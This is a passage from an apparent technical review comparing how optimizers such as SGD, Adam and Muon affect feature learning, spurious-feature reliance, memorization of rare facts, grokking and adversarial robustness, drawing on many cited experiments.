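This theory assumes that every step uses the whole dataset. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that with small batches, spectral descent can again learn strong features before weak ones. Noise from the small batches can cause this. For a single weight, orthogonalizing the gradient leaves only its sign, so gradients of 4 and 1 both produce a step of 1. If small batches add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10, the sign is often wrong, and the average steps become 0.31 and 0.08, which is almost the original four-to-one ratio. The claim that Muon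 lacks simplicity bias therefore depends on the batch size.

### The routing task

Dragutinović and Ranganath then tested whether losing this order makes it harder to find shared structure. Their network had seven input sources and seven output sources, somewhat like a simple version of a model that handles text, images and sound. The task was always to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors, but each input source encoded the numbers differently. Each input source had its own linear encoder, each output source had its own linear decoder, and all information passed through one shared 64-by-64 layer.

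Training included only 14 of the 49 possible pairs of input and output sources. The common layer was large enough to memorize these pairs separately. A network that instead translated every input into a common code would also be correct on the 35 pairs left out of training.

SGD learned the shared code and got the unseen pairs right, while spectral descent fit the 14 training pairs but did poorly on the unseen ones. Both reached essentially zero training loss, so training loss can't explain the difference. The shared layer had an approximate rank of 4, the dimension of the underlying task, when trained with SGD, and a much higher effective rank when trained with spectral descent. A more even spectrum can therefore also come from memorizing cases separately.

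The proposed explanation is that a direction in the common layer receives a gradient from every pair that uses it. Under gradient descent, directions that many pairs use grow faster, so the network learns the shared solution before the separate ones. Orthogonalization removes this advantage, so other factors, such as the random starting weights, determine which solution it learns.

This experiment is good evidence that the update rule can determine whether a network finds shared structure, but weaker evidence about Muon, because it used spectral descent rather than full Muon and the network was linear. Each batch also contained one example from every training pair, which made the gradients less noisy than if the pairs had been drawn randomly. More noise might have restored some of the preference for the shared solution.

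### An extra pixel that reveals the digit

A second experiment, by Dragutinović and Ranganath, compared full Muon with Adam and with SGD with momentum. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits after adding one bright pixel to every training image, in a different position for each digit. The network could therefore classify the training images by the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They tuned each optimizer separately and measured accuracy on images with and without the pixel.

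With all three optimizers, the networks came to rely on the pixel, so their accuracy on images without it eventually fell. At a pixel intensity of 1, this accuracy peaked higher with SGD than with Adam or Muon. With Muon, the gap between accuracy with and without the pixel also appeared earlier in training.

The ranking changed as the pixel became brighter. Above an intensity of about 3.5, SGD did worse than the other two, while Muon's peak accuracy hardly fell. A possible explanation comes from the two-direction model, in which gradient descent learns the digit's shape almost completely before it starts on the pixel if the shape is the stronger direction, but learns the pixel first if the pixel is stronger. Spectral descent learns both at the same rate in either case, so the pixel's brightness matters less.

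SGD's advantage at low intensity is useful only if training stops at the right moment. Finding that moment required test images without the pixel, which someone unaware of the spurious feature would not have. The networks were also not matched on loss at their peaks, so this experiment is about the order of learning rather than where training ends.

### When the simple feature is the wrong one

In other experiments, SGD's simplicity bias was a disadvantage. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies points in a plane, where one class forms a cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent. Assuming unlimited data and a simplified loss, the paper proves that gradient descent makes all the neurons of a two-layer ReLU network point along the horizontal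 axis, which gives a straight boundary. Sign descent also uses the vertical axis, because it takes a full-sized step even where the gradient is small.

On this task, at a comparable training loss, Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent on new points. Adam's decision boundary was less bent when it trained with batches of 50 than with the whole dataset at once, which suggests that noise brings back some simplicity bias in Adam as well.

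The gap was much larger in a test with handwritten digits. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues put a red patch on every 0 and a green patch on every 1 and 2, then trained a two-layer network with each optimizer to separate the 0s from the rest, stopping at a training loss of 0.005. When they swapped the patch colours in the test images, the Adam network classified 86% correctly and the SGD network 66.6%. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. They report no spread across seeds for this test, which is a weakness because accuracy on altered images can vary a lot between seeds.

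They did use five seeds for an artificial task in which eight input bits together determined the label and one other bit usually matched the label. To measure what a network had learned, they retrained only its last layer to predict either the reliable feature or the spurious one. The table compares the optimizers at the lowest training loss that both reached, with the spread in parentheses.

| Starting weights | Optimizer | Test accuracy (%) | Reliable feature | Spurious feature |
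|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | SGD | 89.6 (1.9) | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Normal | Adam | 97.9 (0.7) | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Uniform | SGD | 95.6 (2.1) | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | Adam | 97.3 (0.6) | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Adam did better in both cases, but changing how the starting weights were drawn cut its lead in test accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.7, which is within the spread. The optimizer's effect therefore depends on how the weights are initialized, which people rarely report as important.

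The evidence is mixed on four standard datasets with known spurious features. The relevant measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as land birds photographed over water. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks four times with each optimizer.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | SGD, worst group (%) | Adam, worst group (%) | SGD, average (%) | Adam, average (%) |
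|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 72.0 (0.9) | 73.4 (2.6) | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| CelebA | Gender | 67.6 (3.1) | 68.2 (2.7) | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 54.4 (1.6) | 67.2 (1.9) | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| CivilComments | Demographic terms | 43.7 (4.2) | 69.6 (2.2) | 73.0 | 83.7 |

They describe Adam's worst-group accuracy as significantly better, but on the two image datasets the gaps are smaller than the spread. They also tried several settings for Adam on those datasets but only one for SGD. The gaps are large on the text datasets. On CivilComments, though, SGD was also much less accurate on average, so its low worst-group accuracy may be partly due to fitting the task poorly. MultiNLI is more convincing because the average accuracies differed by less than two points and the worst-group accuracies by almost 13.

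### Rare groups and classes

A feature can also be weak because few examples contain it. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out what happens in a linear model when some classes are rare. If a class makes up a fraction *p* of the data, the length of its average input is μ and the noise has variance σ², gradient descent learns it at the rate

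$$\mu^2 p + \sigma^2,$$

so it learns common classes faster. Spectral descent increases the weights for all classes equally until each reaches its final value.

In one example, μ = 1, σ² = 0.125, and the most common and rarest classes make up 50% and 20% of the data. When the most common class's weight has moved 71% of the way to its final value, the rarest class's weight has moved 48% of the way under gradient descent and 93% under spectral descent. But the loss in this model is convex and has a single minimum, so both methods end with the same weights, and spectral descent's advantage on the rarest class exists only if training stops early.

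Experiments with real networks gave similar results. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where 99% of the examples of each digit had the same colour, and on photographs in which common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones. Muon did about as well on the common cases as two similar optimizers based on other norms, and better on the rare cases, especially early in training.

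Muon's advantage over Adam was less consistent. On images that stacked a digit on top of a photograph, Muon led early and Adam later caught up. On CelebA, the two were comparable after longer fine-tuning, and on MultiNLI Adam was slightly better, although Muon still beat SGD on both datasets. Every optimizer was tuned extensively, so these comparisons also support the claim that SGD has a particular weakness here. When people know which groups are rare, giving those groups more weight in the loss evens out learning more than Muon does, but Muon doesn't require this knowledge.

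These results do not contradict the pixel experiment. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues showed that colour was the strongest direction in the coloured-digit data, but in the pixel experiment, shape was probably a stronger feature than the faint extra pixel.

### Fractured representations

Networks can also produce almost the same output while differing in their internal organization. Kumar, Clune and colleagues proposed that gradient-based training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, in which individual features have no stable meaning and each concept is spread over many overlapping neurons. Their main evidence came from Picbreeder, a website where people selected pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that drew them. The evolved networks had neat, reusable parts. When SGD trained a network with a compatible architecture to draw nearly the same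 picture, the network's internal features were fragmented.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) investigated whether gradient-based training can avoid this. Their networks took a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, and the target images included a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. After training, they repeatedly deleted neurons that were very similar to others in the same layer and retrained the rest. They then changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture's meaning had changed. The compositional score was the fraction of weights that passed this test.

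Three standard pruning methods scored zero. With the similarity-based method, scores were better for Muon than for Adam, and improved further when Muon used 20 Newton–Schulz iterations instead of five. Pictures of the networks' internal features also looked less fractured with Muon. But Muon reached a lower training loss than Adam, and lower still with 20 iterations. Do and colleagues attribute the improvement to these lower losses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Muon would produce a less fractured network at the same loss.

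The score is also defined inconsistently. The main text counts a weight as compositional if the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the object is still the same. But the prompt in the appendix asks whether the picture has changed meaningfully, so "yes" would mean the opposite. Architecture had a very strong effect too. For the skull, the structure appeared with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13.

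A simpler test, in which small networks combined striped patterns, provides slightly better evidence about the optimizer. Do and colleagues stopped training at a fixed low loss where possible and excluded networks that had clearly failed to learn. Muon most often produced neurons that each tracked one pattern, followed by SGD and then Adam. Adam had learned more varied features in the coloured-patch experiments, but by this measure its features were not better organized.

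Lower loss doesn't always mean better features. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) compared Adam and SGD in 24 runs on small sparse autoencoders. At the highest learning rate, Adam's loss was nearly 50% lower than SGD's, but a linear classifier worked about equally well on the features from both. Part of the loss in that task was apparently unrelated to how useful the features were.

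### When more varied features are better

Researchers often describe Adam's or Muon's features as richer, and Ruan and colleagues report that Muon, Adam and SGD learn features of systematically different quality when given the same training budget. Learning more features tends to help when the strongest feature in the data is spurious, or when the weaker features belong to rare groups that matter. It tends to hurt when the strongest feature is reliable and the weaker ones are spurious, or when the network should find one rule that covers many cases.

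Weak directions can also be noise. Suppose the earlier two-direction model has a third direction, with a strength of 0.1, that appears in the training sample only by chance. At time 6, when gradient descent has learned the two real directions, it has learned only about 3% of this one, so stopping then leaves out most of the noise. Spectral descent learns the noise completely at time 0.32, before it finishes either of the real directions. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity bias can improve performance on new data of the same kind as the training data.

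In the task with eight reliable bits, Adam learned the spurious bit early and then largely discarded it, while SGD kept it. Adam's network did better because it had replaced one feature with another, so learning "richer" features doesn't always mean keeping more of them.

A network can learn a useful feature without relying on it. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images that showed a digit above a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. On the group of images each network classified worst, accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining just the last layer on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label raised these figures to 84.7% and 71.0%. Both networks had therefore learned useful features of the vehicles, Adam's more so than SGD's, but their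 original last layers made poor use of those features.

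## Memorization and the learning of rare facts

An optimizer that trains weak directions as fast as strong ones should also help a network learn things that appear only a few times in its training data. Some of these are worth knowing, such as an obscure person's birthplace, while others are errors or private details. Researchers call learning any of them memorization, but the word covers at least three abilities, and an optimizer can strengthen one without strengthening the others.

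### Three meanings of memorization

The first ability is storing rare but true facts. Researchers measure it by asking the model questions about its training data and grouping the answers by how often each fact appeared there.

Memorization can also mean fitting noise, or learning examples that are wrong or follow no pattern. Researchers usually test for this by corrupting part of the training data and measuring accuracy on that part. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026), for example, gave 5% to 30% of the training images wrong labels and checked how many of those labels the network learned.

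The last is reproducing training text word for word. Researchers give the model the beginning of a training passage and compare its continuation with the original. A passage is 32-extractable if the model continues it exactly from a prompt of 32 tokens (word fragments). *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses this definition but questions whether such a strict test is robust. A softer measure, Rouge-L, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between.

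A model can answer questions about a fact without being able to recite any sentence that contains it, and the reverse can also happen.

### A matrix that stores facts

The main theory of why Muon helps with rare facts treats a weight matrix as a linear associative memory. Each fact is a pair of vectors, a cue *u* (such as "the birthplace of Ana") and an answer *v* ("Miami"). The matrix stores *K* facts as a sum of outer products:

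$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k u_k^\top.$$

If the cues have length one and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying *W* by one cue removes every other term and returns the right answer, because

$$W u_j = \sum_k v_k\,(u_k^\top u_j) = v_j.$$

Suppose training starts from a zero matrix and fact *k* makes up a fraction *p*ₖ of the data. With many facts, the negative gradient is roughly the sum of *p*ₖ*v*ₖ*u*ₖᵀ, so its singular values are the frequencies of the facts. As with rare classes, gradient descent therefore favours frequent facts, while Muon gives all the facts about equal weight in its update.

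Muon can learn rare facts much better than gradient descent in a single step. Suppose 200 of 1,000 facts make up 80% of the data and the other 800 share the remaining 20%, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. If one large gradient descent step raises the probability of the common facts to 99%, the rare facts reach only 0.2%, barely above the 0.1% from guessing. With one Muon step, both groups reach about 99%.

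Wang and colleagues prove the general version of this for data with one common and one rare group. If the best-learned fact has an error of at most ε after Muon training, the worst-learned fact has an error of at most about ε(1 + *c* log *K*/*K*), where *K* is the number of facts and *c* is a constant, however unequal the frequencies are. This result holds for any number of Muon steps, while their theorem for gradient descent and sign descent covers only one step. With sign descent and one unfavourable choice of overlapping vectors, the probability the model assigns to the worst-learned fact shrinks at least as fast as *K*^(−0.3).

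*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for facts with many different frequencies, and shows that rare facts slow down gradient descent. It also explains that sign descent could match Muon if it worked in coordinates that gave each fact its own axis, but in practice nobody knows those coordinates.

These theorems favour Muon partly because they leave plenty of room in the memory. Perpendicular cues require at least as many dimensions as facts, whereas language models store many more facts than they have dimensions. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, study a crowded memory with γ randomly drawn facts per dimension, all equally frequent. They measure how secure a memory is by its margin-to-spread ratio:

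$$\frac{\text{score of the right answer} - \text{mean score of the wrong answers}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong scores}}.$$

After one step from zero, gradient descent provably has the higher ratio once γ is large enough, and its advantage over Muon approaches a factor of 3π/8, or about 1.18. In simulations with many steps, Muon was ahead when γ was small and gradient descent was ahead when γ was large. A likely reason is that in a crowded memory each direction of the gradient mixes many facts, so equalizing the directions no longer equalizes the facts. All the facts were equally common, so this result doesn't show what happens to rare facts in a crowded memory.

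### Rare facts in a trained language model

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on their 160-million-parameter language models by training some weight matrices with Muon and the rest with Adam, to see whether Muon's advantage comes from the matrices thought to store facts. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. In the attention part, the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves.

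| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of Muon's full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All | 3.565 | 100% |

Muon helped the value and output matrices much more than the query and key matrices. Size doesn't explain the difference, since both pairs have the same number of parameters. The pattern was the same in models with a different kind of feed-forward layer and in models with 700 million parameters. It fits the memory theory but doesn't prove it, because the value and output matrices do more than store facts.

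In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues measured factual recall directly. They invented biographies and trained the models to answer six questions about each person, covering details such as birthplace, university and employer. The person who appeared most often had 196,608 training examples, while the 16,384 who appeared least often had six each. The table shows the percentage of answers whose first token was correct after 10,000 training steps.

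| Examples per person | Muon | Muon, except query and key | Muon, query and key only | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 42.2 |
| 24 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 6 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 28.6 | 26.4 | 12.6 |

The gap between Muon and Adam for the rarest people is far too large to be noise: it is more than 70 points, while the standard deviations are at most five points.

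However, this comparison gives the optimizers the same training budget, so much of the gap may come from Muon learning faster. For people with 24 examples, Adam's accuracy rose from 29.8% at step 5,000 to 89.0% at step 10,000. Muon made a similar jump earlier, from 38.6% at step 2,000 to 96.4% at step 5,000. With more training, Adam might also have learned the facts about the rarest people. In the one-layer model, the imbalance between common and rare facts also grew at first and then shrank as the loss fell.

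### Shuffled text

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* tested whether Muon also makes it easier to memorize text that has no pattern. The researchers took 40 million tokens of web text, cut them into blocks of 1,024, and shuffled the tokens within about half the blocks. Shuffling keeps the words but removes the grammar and meaning, so a model can continue a shuffled block correctly only if it has memorized it. They trained GPT-2-small models on the mixture, gave them 128 tokens of a training block, and checked whether they predicted the next 1, 8 or 16 tokens exactly. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, with the training loss in the last row.

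| Text and number of tokens | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 1 token | 93.4 | 90.1 | 88.9 |
| Clean, 8 tokens | 60.3 | 49.8 | 44.8 |
| Clean, 16 tokens | 40.8 | 29.7 | 25.4 |
| Shuffled, 1 token | 32.9 | 55.8 | 65.0 |
| Shuffled, 8 tokens | 1.3 | 7.0 | 12.2 |
| Shuffled, 16 tokens | 0.0 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Training loss | 2.310 | 1.440 | 1.143 |

All three models learned the clean text much faster than the shuffled text. The Muon-trained model's recall of shuffled text began to rise much earlier than the other two models', and its recall of clean text ended lowest. The researchers conclude that Muon tends to memorize before it fully learns the patterns in the data, and suggest this may explain its weaker gains after fine-tuning on mathematics.

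There is fairly good evidence of rote learning but weaker evidence that Muon learned fewer patterns, because the clean blocks were also training text. Models of this size trained on 8 billion tokens of web text had a validation loss of about 3, so they gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 5%. An accuracy of around 90% on 40 million tokens must therefore come largely from memorizing the blocks. On that reading, the SGD model memorized the largest amount of clean text, and the Muon model memorized the largest amount of shuffled text. Showing that Muon learned fewer patterns would require testing it on clean text that was not in the training data.

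The training losses also differ greatly, and the Muon model's lower loss could by itself explain why it had memorized more of the shuffled text, since the other models might have caught up with longer training. The lower loss doesn't explain why the Muon model's recall of clean text was lower. A learning rate that favoured the shuffled text doesn't explain it either, because the researchers chose each optimizer's learning rate for the best accuracy on clean text. But the table gives one figure per optimizer without a spread across seeds, and Muon and AdamW differ by only 1.2 points on single clean tokens.

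### Whether rare facts and noise are the same to an optimizer

Muon's better recall of rare facts and its faster rote learning look like the same effect. The universities, employers and birthplaces in the biographies were drawn from lists, so nothing about a person's name helps predict them. For the network, these facts are as arbitrary as shuffled sentences. The associative memory also has no term for truth, so a false statement contributes as much to the gradient as a true one that appears equally often.

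But the two effects should no longer occur together when a fact and an error compete for the same cue. If a question appears five times with the right answer and once with a wrong one, then in the simple memory model the two answers form a single direction of the gradient, weighted five to one. Muon rescales that whole direction, so the ratio stays the same, at least if no other question has the same answers. Muon should therefore amplify an isolated error, but not one outnumbered by correct answers to the same question.

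Rare facts can also have patterns that random ones lack. A model that knows a village is in Portugal can make a good guess about which language people speak there. The invented biographies don't test this kind of learning, and faster rote learning might help or hinder it. A useful experiment would be to train models on true and false statements that appear equally often, then compare the optimizers at the same training loss on both kinds of statement and on new facts that follow from the true ones.

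### Grokking

A network that has memorized its training examples can still find a rule later. In grokking, such a network at first does no better than chance on new examples, then generalizes suddenly after much more training. The standard example is arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, and researchers test it on the rest.

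*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) reported that, across several small arithmetic tasks, networks trained with Muon took 103 epochs on average to reach 95% accuracy on unseen examples, compared with 153 for AdamW. If Muon simply favoured memorizing over learning rules, we would expect it to take longer than AdamW.

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, investigated which part of Muon causes the speedup. (This is not the Wang who ran the biography experiment.) Muon orthogonalizes its update and, in this version, multiplies it by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape. Wang tested these parts separately on a one-layer transformer with five seeds. The table gives the step at which accuracy first reached 95% and the step after which it stayed at or above 95% until training ended.

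| Update rule | First reached 95% | Stayed above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Shape factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Orthogonalization therefore accounts for the speedup. The two optimizers also produced networks that represented the numbers differently, despite similar accuracy on unseen examples. When the networks reached the threshold, the largest singular value was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. The number embeddings learned with AdamW concentrated on a few wave frequencies, as in the known solution to this task, while those learned with Muon were spread over many.

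Muon's advantage is less reliable than it appears from these averages. On subtraction, standard Muon took longer than AdamW (8,925 steps versus 5,850), although Muon without the shape factor took about as long as AdamW. In Wang's separate sweep over learning rates, the stable figure for Muon at the same rate was 4,744 steps rather than 1,856, so at least one of those networks fell back below 95% accuracy after first reaching it.

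Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, found that networks often lose accuracy on unseen examples after grokking. This happened in all nine Muon settings and in four of the seven AdamW settings that had grokked. Muon grokked earlier, after a median of 5,400 steps compared with 8,300 for AdamW, but the AdamW setting had been chosen for stability and the Muon setting for speed. When they compared the fastest run of each, Muon took 5,400 steps and AdamW took 6,300.

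They traced five of the collapses to a single update of the readout, the last layer, which turns internal activations into answers. Restoring the old readout recovered most or all of the accuracy, and a newly trained linear readout reached 98% to 100% accuracy on unseen examples at the collapsed checkpoints they tested. The network had therefore kept the information needed for the task. AdamW trains the readout in this setup, so the update that caused the collapse didn't come from Muon. A more precise calculation of the loss prevented the collapse in all five runs, so rounding errors in the usual calculation were part of the cause. The more precise calculation didn't prevent collapses in another architecture with added normalization.

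Muon's steps don't shrink with the gradient, which may be one reason for both the speed and the instability. Janati and colleagues found that, at a training loss of about 10⁻⁷, Muon's updates stayed nearly constant as the gradient changed. The weights can therefore keep changing quickly after the network has memorized its examples, which can help it reach the rule sooner, but they can also keep changing after it has learned the rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because lowering Muon's learning rate tenfold after grokking did not stop the collapses.

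### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

The best evidence at matched training loss concerns the learning rate. *TRAP* (2026) measured how much language models revealed about private training text after training at different rates. On its MedCase dataset, with every seed, models trained at a lower rate leaked less at every level of fit to the training data. Even when all the models had essentially zero training loss, those trained at the highest and lowest rates differed by 0.3 to 0.4 on a score based on the probability of the private text. The size of the effect depended on which score was used. A high learning rate might make a model more confident about all text, which would raise the probability-based score without revealing much about any particular person.

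Batch size can also matter. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same total amount of text, using batches of 0.5 to 2 million tokens. Larger batches led to more word-for-word recall, mainly of passages that had appeared more than 32 times. This fits the earlier finding that noise from small batches can restore a preference for strong features. But larger batches also meant fewer updates, so noise may not be the cause.

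The effect of weight decay on memorization depends on the model. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) recorded when small generative models began to follow the rule behind their training data and when they began to copy examples. In a GPT-style model, stronger weight decay generally delayed copying, and the gap between learning the rule and copying was longest at a weight decay of λ = 0.3. Weight decay had no strong effect in a diffusion transformer, a model that generates data by gradually removing noise.

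The choice of optimizer doesn't always affect when a model starts to memorize. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), a small diffusion model began to copy its training sequences at about the same time with Adam and with SGD, when each used the highest learning rate at which training still converged.

### Extracting training text

Word-for-word recall is a privacy risk because someone with access to a model may be able to recover text that was never meant to be public. The shuffled-text experiment suggests that the riskiest optimizer depends on the kind of text. Models trained with SGD reproduced 16 tokens of ordinary text most often but never reproduced 16 tokens of shuffled text, while models trained with Muon sometimes did. Passwords and telephone numbers are more like shuffled text than like ordinary prose, so Muon might make them easier to extract. Nobody appears to have tested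 this in large models at matched loss, and when models are trained on trillions of tokens, most passages are repeated far less often than they were in training these small models.

Comparing privacy across optimizers is also difficult because the best attack may depend on the optimizer. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) reconstructs training images from the weights of small networks trained to a loss of around 10⁻⁷. It uses a different attack for each of SGD, Adam and Muon, matched to the norm associated with that optimizer, since an attack designed only for SGD could make the other two look safer than they are. The study also checks whether the attacks recover individual training images, because averages over all reconstructions can favour Adam, whose reconstructions are generic images.

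Changing the loss is a more direct way to reduce word-for-word recall than changing the optimizer. *Apertus* (2025) trained two language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss so that a model is never trained to predict a whole passage. It inserted passages from old books into the training data at different frequencies, and recall of these passages, measured by Rouge-L, stayed at the baseline however often they had appeared.

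## Robustness to corrupted, shifted and adversarial inputs

A network that does well on ordinary test data can still fail when its inputs change. Corruptions are accidental damage to an input, such as blur, sensor noise or typing errors. Distribution shift means the inputs come from a different source than the training data, for example sketches instead of photographs. Adversarial inputs contain a small change that an attacker computed to cause a mistake.

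### Why one kind of robustness need not bring another

In a linear model with the score *w*·*x*, an attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε can change the score by up to ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, ‖*w*‖₂. An attacker who can change every entry of the input by up to ε can change the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖*w*‖₁. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have Euclidean length one, so they are equally robust to the first attacker, but the second attacker can change the score twice as much with the weights (½, ½, ½, ½).

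Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack. Noise of length ε typically changes the score by about ε‖*w*‖₂/√*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √*d* is about 388, so a model can classify very noisy images correctly and still fail under a tiny attack.

A network can be more robust to noise than another but less robust to adversarial attacks. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) tested two networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Under strong noise, a pretrained vision transformer classified 91% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for a convolutional network trained from scratch. Under a weak adversarial attack, the transformer's accuracy was 6% and the convolutional network's was 71%.

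These bounds are of little use for distribution shift, because it has no natural size limit. Performance under shift depends on whether the features a model relies on still predict the answer.

Robustness also means little without accuracy. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. The paper revisits the problem that Wilson and colleagues designed to make adaptive methods generalize badly, and shows that the SGD solution is also more robust on it to both kinds of attack. But the SGD solution is the better classifier on that problem, so a fairer test would compare optimizers that are about equally accurate on clean data.

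### SGD and Adam under noise and attack

Ma and colleagues made this comparison with convolutional networks on seven image datasets. They trained three networks with each of SGD, Adam and RMSProp, and chose each optimizer's learning rate by accuracy on clean validation images. The table gives percent accuracy on three of the datasets under fairly strong noise and attacks.

| Dataset | Optimizer | Clean | Noise | Attack, limited distance | Attack, limited change per pixel |
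|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 98.7 | 95.6 | 66.3 | 31.5 |
| MNIST | Adam | 99.1 | 89.3 | 54.7 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 90.2 | 68.7 | 37.6 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 90.7 | 58.5 | 29.6 | 13.9 |
| Imagenette | SGD | 89.4 | 67.2 | 44.1 | 14.3 |
| Imagenette | Adam | 89.8 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 6.2 |

SGD and Adam differed by less than a point in clean accuracy but by 38 points in accuracy on noisy Imagenette photographs. RMSProp's results were close to Adam's. SGD had the lowest clean accuracy of the three optimizers on six of the seven datasets, so its robustness didn't come from learning the task better. Adam or RMSProp sometimes did slightly better than SGD under the weakest noise and attacks. SGD's advantage under attack mostly remained when the networks used batch normalization, and it also appeared in an audio classifier.

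Both attacks may happen to favor SGD. In the earlier two-weight classifier, trained only on the input (2, 1), gradient descent ends with weights in the direction (2, 1) and sign descent with weights in the direction (1, 1). The table shows how much an attacker must change that input to reach the decision boundary.

| Limit on the attacker | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.24 | 2.12 |
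| Largest change to any entry | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Sum of the changes | 2.50 | 3.00 |

Sign descent is more robust only when the limit is on the sum of the changes to an image, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. Ma and colleagues did not test such attacks. Deep networks may not follow this pattern, but SGD may be more robust only to certain attacks.

### Frequencies that the training loss ignores

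Ma and colleagues propose an explanation based on the frequencies in images. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to fine checkerboards, and the slow patterns carry most of the strength of natural images. When they removed more than half of the patterns from the training images, networks still classified the original test images about as well as before. The loss therefore hardly constrains how a network responds to the removed patterns.

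They then added equally strong noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by a similar amount for all three optimizers. Noise in higher bands had little effect on the SGD networks but often did much more damage to the Adam and RMSProp networks.

A linear model with three pixels shows how the optimizers can differ. The three wave patterns are a constant (1, 1, 1), a slope (1, 0, −1) and an alternation (1, −2, 1), each scaled to length one. The training inputs contain the constant with variance 0.01 and the slope with variance 0.0025, but never the alternation, so the weight on the alternation does not affect the training loss. The correct weights on the constant and the slope are 5 and 10.

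Gradient descent never changes the weight on the alternation, because the gradient is a combination of training inputs and none of them contain the alternation. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, this weight started at 0.02 and stayed there.

Sign descent moves each pixel's weight by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.01, all three pixel weights rise together for about 110 steps, which changes only the weight on the constant pattern. The gradient for the third pixel then changes sign, so its weight falls while the other two rise. This movement, (1, 1, −1), is partly along the alternating pattern. Over about the next 530 steps, the weight on the alternating pattern drifts to about −4.3, and minimizing the loss never corrects it.

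Both methods end with almost zero loss. For any zero-loss solution, the expected loss under the worst change of length ε is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

The squared length is 125 for gradient descent and about 144 for sign descent, so sign descent's loss under attack is about 15% higher. The simulation gave a ratio of 1.146.

Gradient descent is more robust here partly because its weights started near zero. It doesn't remove weight from unused frequencies, so with thousands of them and large random starting weights, its solution could be very vulnerable too. Weight decay would shrink these leftover weights, but Ma and colleagues switched it off for every optimizer, so their results don't directly apply to AdamW, which people normally use with weight decay.

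For deep networks, they computed an upper bound on how fast the outputs can change with the input, and it was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets. This supports their explanation only weakly, because on CIFAR-100 the bound was only about 3% lower for SGD than for Adam, while average accuracy under noise and attack was 10 points higher. The bound also depends on the scale of the outputs, since doubling the outputs doubles the bound without changing any decisions. A prediction's robustness depends on its margin, the lead of the right answer over its closest rival, divided by how fast that lead can shrink as the input changes.

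### Optimizers under distribution shift

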